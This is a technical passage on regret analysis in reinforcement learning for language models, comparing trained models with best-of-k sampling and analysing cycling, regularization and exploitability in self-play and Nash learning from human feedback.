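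A related result shows that "no-regret" can mean little in practice. Suppose an adversary picks the prompts and their correct responses, but must respect the margin. A learner that explores with uniformly random texts then makes at most about $V^H/\gamma^2$ mistakes, however long it runs. Its regret stops growing, so it is no-regret for rewards of this kind. But for ten-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is at least $10^{50}$ mistakes.

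Scoring partial responses avoids the need for exponentially many scores. If a grader can tell after each token whether the response is still correct, the learner can try tokens at one position until the grader accepts one, then move to the next. In the worst case, the learner needs about $(HV + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ scores. With 1,000 tokens and the same vocabulary and margin as before, this is about $10^{10}$, which is large but conceivable. If the base model gives every correct next token a probability of at least 0.01, the number falls to about $10^7$. The grader must be accurate on partial responses, which is a strong requirement for open-ended tasks.

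Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested both kinds of reward on an artificial task with 128-token responses. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and in four of them the pretrained model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 policy-gradient steps with 1,024 prompts each, scoring only complete responses had not improved any of these four clusters, while scoring partial responses had raised their average.

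They also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, using 64 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over most of the range. At the hardest end, the estimate was zero for both models. This is consistent with the barrier but is weak evidence for it, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

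The hardest problems add to regret only against some comparators. A learner that never solves them has linear regret against a policy that does. But suppose the comparator draws $k = 64$ responses from the base model and returns the best. On a problem where all 64 fail, the comparator fails too, so the learner has no regret there. A learner can therefore compete with best-of-$k$ sampling by making good use of responses the base model can already produce, without learning to solve the hardest problems.

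### Competing with best-of-$k$

Best-of-$k$ sampling is a convenient comparator because we can bound its divergence $D$ from the base model. It can return a response only if one of the $k$ draws produced it, so no response becomes more than $k$ times as likely as under the base model, and $D \le \log k$. For $k = 1{,}000$ this bound is 6.9, the same as the divergence of a comparator that always gives one optimal response with base probability 0.001. An exact Hedge learner's average reward over 345 rounds would therefore be within 0.1 of best-of-1,000's.

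Best-of-$k$ with a perfect checker succeeds when at least one of $k$ responses is correct. The probability of this is a common benchmark measure called pass@$k$. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions and found that the trained model has a higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but the base model overtakes it as $k$ grows.

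An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves every problem 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on 70 out of 100 problems, and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 30:

| Responses per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | 100% | 71% |

The trained model is far better than the base model when each gets one attempt. But best-of-256 sampling from the base model would solve every problem, so the trained model earns 0.37 less reward per round than that comparator. If training has stopped improving the model, its regret against that comparator grows linearly.

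A crossing always implies a loss of this kind, because wherever the base model's pass@$k$ is higher than the trained model's, it is also higher than the trained model's success rate with one attempt. The converse doesn't hold, because a trained model can lead at every $k$ and still do worse in one attempt than the base model does in 1,000.

A crossing also suggests that training departed from Hedge. On a fixed reward, exact Hedge updates never lower the total probability of the optimal responses to a prompt, so they can't lower pass@$k$ for any $k$. This evidence is indirect, because benchmark problems are not in the training data, and even exact Hedge updates might make the model worse on such problems.

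Large values of $k$ can also reward guessing. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser has a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A comparator that selects lucky guesses earns the reward, but a model could not learn to match it on new problems.

Majority voting is a fairer comparator in this respect, because it needs no checker. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the trained model's most common answer to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The final model therefore scored almost nine percentage points below a policy built from its own responses.

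### Does training add anything new?

Researchers disagree about what the many-sample comparisons show. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual reading, which is that training has extended a model's abilities if the model solves problems that the base model fails with the same large number of attempts. Under this reading, when a model improves with one attempt but not with many, training has mostly redistributed probability among solutions that the base model could already find. The paper argues that standard methods rarely extend a model's abilities, because the problems that most require new reasoning also give no reward signal, and it proposes a curriculum to overcome this.

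*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that many studies support the first reading, and that base models already show behaviours such as backtracking and checking their work. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also cite work by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, without further training, matched or beat reinforcement learning. Where that holds, the trained model has no advantage over a fixed policy that was available from the start.

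On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the model on simple subtasks it can already solve sometimes, and that the model then combines them into solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic number of samples to include a solution. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 4% of the time.

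The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In this example, training only sharpens each step, yet it makes the complete solution about 45 million times as likely. The barrier theorem doesn't rule this out, because its worst cases include no easier prompts from which the learner could pick up the missing steps.

The example also shows that best-of-$k$ sampling can be a weak comparator. Best-of-1,000 would almost never solve the long problem, so a learner that improves in this way could have negative regret against it and still have high regret against the best policy the network can represent. The many-sample comparisons can't reveal this, because both the base model and the trained model may be far from that policy.

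### Entropy and reward

Entropy is an easier sign of lost alternatives to track, because developers can measure it throughout training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* cites several studies in which entropy fell during training, and others in which pass@$k$ often fell below the base model's. These results suggest, but do not establish, that models lose diversity as they gain reward.

Some loss of entropy is unavoidable, since a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers left. How much it loses depends on the update rule. Suppose the base model gives correct answers with total probability 0.001, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings. Exact Hedge updates move all the probability to these wordings and keep them equally likely, so the final entropy is $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9. REINFORCE ends with the same maximum reward, but it tends to favour the wordings it happened to draw early,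 so it may end with a single wording and an entropy of zero.

Entropy is therefore a poor measure of regret on a fixed reward. In Park and colleagues' clipping experiment, for example, removing upper clipping improved coverage but hardly changed average accuracy, so it would hardly have changed regret against best-of-32 sampling from the base model either.

### Longer runs and reference resets

If short runs fall behind the best available policy, longer ones might catch up. ProRL periodically resets the reference policy because, according to Huang and colleagues, the penalty for leaving a fixed reference had come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. Resetting is also the recommended remedy in the theory of coverage collapse. ProRL improved steadily at first, but Liu and colleagues report that its performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps and that its mathematics results then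 worsened with further training.

Liu and colleagues restarted from the 3,000-step checkpoint and drew 512 responses per prompt instead of 16. Performance then began to rise again. A response with probability 0.001 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 but in 40% of groups of 512. The larger groups need 32 times as many responses per prompt, but they waste fewer prompts and use the hardware more efficiently. They found that throughput nearly doubled and that the larger groups gave better results for the same training time.

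Their explanation concerns the good responses that a group misses, and it simplifies the problem to choosing a single token. When the drawn tokens earn a positive reward overall, the update lowers the logits of every token that was not drawn, including the correct ones. A token with probability 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small groups left some correct tokens less likely than at the start. With very large groups, every correct token gained probability.

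The same network did better after the restart, so the plateau was not its limit. While ProRL was stuck, it therefore earned less reward in every round than a policy the network could represent would have. The result is less informative about how ProRL compares with best-of-$k$ sampling from the original base model, because that comparison would require the base model's success rate at large $k$ on the same problems.

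The plateau shows that resetting the reference is not enough in practice. It doesn't refute the theory of resets, because Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to solve each round's problem almost exactly, and their proofs for sampled responses also use large batches. Resetting may not be necessary for stable training either. Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the resulting recipe, ScaleRL, was stable for all 7,400 steps.

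They tracked progress on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each, and fitted the average pass rate $R$ as a function of computing time $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when half the gain has occurred, and $B > 0$ controls how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

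If the curve continued forever, we could use it to answer the fixed-reward question for this recipe. The distance from the ceiling $A$ shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/C^B$, so its average over the run goes to zero for any positive $B$. Regret would then grow more slowly than the number of rounds against a policy with pass rate $A$, but linearly against any policy with a higher pass rate.

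Some recipes probably level off below the best policy their network can represent, because the fitted ceilings differ between recipes. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with one that limits the probability ratio but keeps the gradient also raised it substantially. If these estimates are right, the recipe with the 0.52 ceiling would lose at least 0.09 per round in the long run to a policy that nearly the same network can represent, even though the reward function never changes. But the estimates are extrapolations, and no finite run can show that a curve stays flat.

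## What happens when the reward comes from a model that is also learning?

When a policy trains against an opponent that is also learning, its reward function changes with every update, so only a guarantee on adversarial regret applies. Even for a no-regret algorithm, that guarantee covers only the average of its policies, and the policy itself may keep cycling. Regularizing towards a fixed policy makes it converge, but to an equilibrium slightly different from the original game's. In games where exploitability can be measured exactly, policy gradients with enough entropy regularization do at least as well as deep-learning methods built on regret minimization, but the evidence for language models is much weaker.

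The learning model may also be a judge. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on which policy wrote its training responses, so developers have to retrain it as the policy changes. An adversarial regret bound covers the resulting sequence of rewards. But a judge trained to be accurate is not an opponent in a zero-sum game, so the average-policy theorem for debate does not apply to it. The rest of this section is about opponents.

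### Cycling in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, say a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. At equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. If two Hedge learners both start with probability 0.5 on rock and 0.25 on each of the others, paper does best at first, so both move towards paper. Then scissors does best, then rock, and so on.

This cycle never settles down. The logarithmic identity behind the Hedge bound shows why, if we take the uniform policy $\pi^\star$ as the comparator. That policy earns exactly 0 against any opponent, so the identity becomes

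$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t) + \log Z_t$$

Because the exponential function is convex, $\log Z_t$ is at least $\eta$ times the learner's average reward, which is 0 when it plays a copy of itself. The divergence from equilibrium therefore never falls, and it rises in every round unless the policy is uniform. If the two players have different policies, the same argument applies to the sum of their divergences, because their rewards sum to 0.

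From this starting point, every later policy loses at least 0.13 per game to a best-responding opponent. The average policy still improves, because both learners have low regret. With the best step size for each run length, the Hedge bound gives:

| Rounds | Average policy's loss to a best response | Final policy's loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 0.017 | at least 0.13 |
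| 1,000,000 | at most 0.0017 | at least 0.13 |

Noise doesn't solve the problem. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play under a randomized version of multiplicative weights concentrates around deterministic choices, although regret in a simulated game with ten options grew only like $\sqrt t$. Deterministic choices are easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who notices and chooses paper. The paths of play can even be chaotic, as *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) discusses.

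Other no-regret methods cycle too. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, runs a separate regret minimizer at every decision point. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) proves that if both players start CFR from the same non-uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors, their average policies converge to uniform while the policies themselves never converge.

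### Deploying only the final network

Developers usually deploy the last iterate, which is the final network. To deploy the average iterate, they would have to keep the earlier networks and pick one at random for each conversation. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes storing and running all the past models as prohibitive. Random picking requires running only one model per conversation, so the main difficulty is storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 10,000 checkpoints would take 140 terabytes. A random sample of 100 checkpoints would take 1.4 terabytes and approximate the average.

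Averaging the weights takes fewer computing resources, but a network with averaged weights doesn't generally play the average policy. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of weights in two settings when training models to summarize text. The judge preferred the averaged model to the final one 66% of the time in one setting and 48% in the other.

### A pull towards a fixed policy

Magnetic mirror descent makes the final policy itself converge. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define it with two KL penalties, one towards the latest policy and one towards a fixed policy, which they call the magnet. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the magnet and $\beta$ as the strength of its pull, the next policy maximizes

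$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_t(y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \Big[\pi_t(y)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta r_t(y)}\Big]^{1/(1+\beta\eta)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is Hedge. With a positive $\beta$, the outer exponent slightly shrinks the influence of all earlier rewards each round, which damps the cycle. If the magnet is uniform, the pull equals an entropy bonus, because a policy's divergence from uniform is a constant minus its entropy.

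Let $L$ be the largest payoff in absolute value. Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players use this rule with $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, their total divergence from a particular pair of policies shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\beta$ per round. In rock-paper-scissors with $\beta = \eta = 0.1$, this guarantees that the divergence falls a hundredfold within 463 rounds. With $\beta = \eta = 0.01$, it guarantees the same drop within about 46,000 rounds.

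The limit is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the payoff of $y$ against the other player's policy. This is generally not a Nash equilibrium, but we can bound the difference. Each player's policy is optimal once the penalty counts, so switching to another policy $\pi$ can raise the player's actual payoff by at most

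$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With a uniform magnet and $N$ options, the gain is at most $\beta\log N$. This bound is about 0.11 for three options and $\beta = 0.1$. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the two equilibria coincide by symmetry.

For a language model, the natural magnet is the base model. With $\beta = 0.01$, an opponent who switches to an argument that the base model would give with probability 0.001 can gain at most 0.07. If that probability is $10^{-100}$, the bound is 2.3, which is more than the largest possible gain of 2 when payoffs range from −1 to 1. The limit policy is therefore safe against opponents who stay near the base model, but others may be able to exploit it with very unusual arguments.

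With a constant pull, the algorithm also loses the no-regret property, just as it does with a fixed reference. To avoid this, Sokota and colleagues tried two changes in small games: weakening the pull over time, and letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. In both cases the final policy approached a Nash equilibrium about as fast as CFR or faster, though an improved version of CFR did best.

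Optimistic multiplicative weights is another remedy, and it needs no pull. It counts the latest reward twice and subtracts the one before it, which in effect predicts the opponent's next move. According to *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021), the method's last iterate converges in zero-sum games that have a unique equilibrium.

### Exploitability in poker, hex and tic-tac-toe

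In small games, a computer can find the best response to a policy exactly. Hennes and colleagues used exact best responses to compare the softmax policy gradient with NeuRD, their rule that skips the softmax derivative. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, even the average policy of the softmax gradient stopped short of equilibrium, while NeuRD's kept approaching it. When both methods used tables, NeuRD also got closer to equilibrium in Leduc poker, a game with 936 distinguishable situations.

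Hennes and colleagues then trained neural networks on Leduc poker, the simpler Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, with 40 random initializations for each method. To make the task harder, they reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 learning iterations without resetting the policies. They measured the final networks rather than averages over training, so they added entropy regularization to both methods and tuned its strength separately for each. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium.

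A much larger comparison favours ordinary policy gradients. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million distinguishable situations each. One is liar's dice, and the others are versions of hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The researchers compared seven methods:

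- Three were generic policy gradients, namely PPO, a variant called PPG, and a neural version of magnetic mirror descent.
- One, ESCHER, was based on CFR.
- Two, NFSP and PSRO, repeatedly train best responses to earlier policies.
- The last, R-NaD, combines a NeuRD-style update with regularization.

They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting, and then ran the best five settings ten more times each. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic policy gradients. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. At least half of PSRO's settings ended at or very near an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value in these games. PSRO's convergence guarantee assumes exact best responses, but a neural network only approximates them.

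These results are about particular implementations. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method based on CFR, four of the five games are similar, and longer training or different settings might change the ranking. Each learner also met only the opponents that its own training produced, so low exploitability doesn't imply low regret on every reward sequence.

The policy gradients also did not come close to equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026) report in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that well-tuned PPO has an exploitability of roughly 0.1 on three of these games. On two of the three, CFR with the whole policy stored in a table reaches about 0.001 or less.

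Fan and Farina attribute part of this gap to noise. PPO estimates a move's value partly from what happens afterwards, which depends on later random choices. When a model trains alone, these choices usually become less random over time. In a game like matching pennies, the players still choose at random at equilibrium, so the noise persists. Both of the first player's moves then have an expected payoff of 0, but each sampled payoff is 1 or −1.

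Their remedy trains a network to predict the value of every possible later move, then averages over those moves instead of relying on the one the policy drew. This lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines. Part of that lead depends on the settings. In one test that varied only the regularization strength, the new method's best result was 3% to 14% better than any baseline's best.

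### Can entropy explain the conflict?

The softmax gradient has linear regret in matching pennies with the forfeit option, yet PPO, which uses the same gradient, does well against learning opponents. Entropy regularization might explain the difference, since Rudolph and colleagues used far more of it than usual. The regularization strengths that worked best in their runs were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Sokota and colleagues earlier found that PPO with one library's default settings did not reliably become less exploitable during training.

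We can test the explanation on the matching-pennies example. An entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ adds $-\beta\log\pi_t(y)$ to the reward of each option. The gradient still multiplies the result by $\pi_t(y)$, but the bonus grows as an option becomes rarer. It therefore slows the fall of tails before the opponent switches and speeds up its recovery afterwards. Repeating the earlier small-step calculation with this bonus, for 10,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, gives approximately:

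| Entropy strength | Rounds from the switch until tails overtakes heads | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.60T$ | $0.40T$ |
| 0.01 | $0.56T$ | $0.31T$ |
| 0.05 | $0.41T$ | $0.01T$ |
| 0.1 | $0.28T$ | $-0.24T$ |

A bonus of typical default strength barely helps, while a strength of 0.05 removes nearly all the regret. At 0.1 the learner switches sides fast enough to beat the best fixed choice. These values agree well with the strengths that worked in the large games, although the units differ somewhat because PPO rescales its advantages. A bonus this strong is usable here because the better side earns 2 more per round than the other. It was not usable in the coverage collapse example, where the two best responses earned nearly the same.

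Fan and Farina varied the strength directly. Averaged over their three games, the exploitability was:

| Regularization strength | PPO | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Too little regularization leaves the policy exploitable, and too much moves the equilibrium itself.

Entropy doesn't explain everything. Hennes and colleagues tuned it for both methods, and the softmax gradient still did worse. One likely reason is that they reversed the rewards, whereas in the five large games the rules stayed fixed and only the opponent changed, mostly in small steps. PPO also normalizes advantages, which helps rare options recover. R-NaD's weaker results suggest that a NeuRD-style update is no great advantage in these games, but R-NaD differs from PPO in several other ways. A cleaner test would be to run PPO on the large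 games with and without the softmax derivative, at the same entropy strength.

An entropy bonus doesn't make the softmax gradient a no-regret algorithm either. With six forfeit options instead of one, the same calculation at strength 0.1 gives a regret of about $0.09T$.

### Nash learning from human feedback

For language models, the most developed theory of this kind concerns preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of people compare three answers. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Then each answer beats one of the others two thirds of the time and loses to the remaining one equally often. These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single score per answer can represent them.

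Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the language model, in which a response's reward is the chance that people prefer it to the opponent's. In the example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives answer 1 the highest score and training makes the language model choose it every time, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

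Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards a reference policy. In each round it first moves the current policy slightly towards the reference, by taking a weighted geometric average of the two. It then makes a Hedge step from that average, with the average itself as the opponent. If $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the penalized game, then after $T$ rounds

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

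The bound applies to the last iterate and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, though, it guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after 80,000 rounds, compared with the 650 generation batches in R1-Zero's training. Each round also requires an exact update, based on how every possible response fares against the averaged policy.

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, converges faster. It takes a trial step, computes the preferences against the resulting policy, and uses them for the real step from the original policy. With exact updates, each round multiplies the divergence by $1-\eta\beta$ for any $\eta$ up to $1/(\beta+3)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and the largest allowed $\eta$, a hundredfold reduction takes about 140 rounds.

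With noisy preferences, EGPO's bound has an extra term of $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise and $N$ is the number of possible responses. If each preference estimate comes from one yes-or-no comparison, $\sigma^2$ can be 0.25. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\beta = 0.1$, the term is then more than 100,000, so the bound is too large to be useful.

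These theorems are about tabular policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses self-play policy gradients for more general policies and proves that the last iterate converges under two main conditions. First, the gradient must be large whenever the policy is far from optimal. The plain softmax gradient meets this condition only if probabilities stay away from zero, so the factor $\pi_t(y)$ matters here as well. Second, the KL penalty must be strong enough. In the paper's experiments, the policy did not always improve steadily when the penalty was weak, but whether a strong penalty is necessary remains an open question in the paper.

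To avoid the second condition, Tiapkin and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, which they update from time to time. Their method then has the same two penalties as magnetic mirror descent, which penalize moving away from a fixed reference policy and from a recent policy. It still needs the condition on the gradient, which nobody has verified for a large language model.

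The experiments with language models use a weaker measure than exploitability. Zhou and colleagues reported win rates between trained models. Munos and colleagues compared 14 models in pairs, with a large language model as the judge, and none of the other 13 beat their best Nash-MD model more than 47% of the time. But those 13 were not trained to beat it, and a model trained to do so might win far more often.

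### Training a fresh opponent

One can estimate a language model's exploitability by freezing it and training a new opponent against it. Freezing the model fixes the opponent's reward function, so training the opponent is ordinary fine-tuning. In a preference game, if the opponent's responses win 58% of comparisons, the frozen model's exploitability is at least 0.08. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.005. The final comparisons should use new samples, because choosing the best of several opponents and measuring its win rate on the same data overstates the gain.

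Sokota and colleagues used this method for games where they couldn't easily compute a best response. They trained each opponent for 10 million steps, the same as the longest-trained policy they tested. A careful measurement can therefore take as much training as the original run.

The earlier test for regret on changing rewards works here too. Suppose the learner used the policies $p_1,\dots,p_T$ against opponents $q_1,\dots,q_T$, and the developers saved the opponents. They can train a single new policy $\hat p$ against opponents drawn at random from this collection. Then, with $u$ as the learner's payoff,

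$$\frac{R_T}{T} \;\ge\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\hat p, q_t) - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q_t)$$

because the best fixed policy does at least as well as $\hat p$. Saving only a random sample of the opponents gives an estimate of the right-hand side.

Both procedures give only lower bounds, because training may not find the best response. The bounds can be far below the true value when the winning strategy is so rare that the new opponent never samples it. An opponent that starts from the same base model and learns by the same rule is also likely to miss the strategies that the frozen policy never learned to counter.

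Developers can make the test more informative by training several opponents from different starting points, or by giving some of them hints about possible attacks. They can also check the test by training a deliberate weakness into a copy of the policy and seeing whether a new opponent finds it. In the games of Rudolph and colleagues, developers could also compare the trained opponent's gain with the exact exploitability, which takes less than two minutes to compute.
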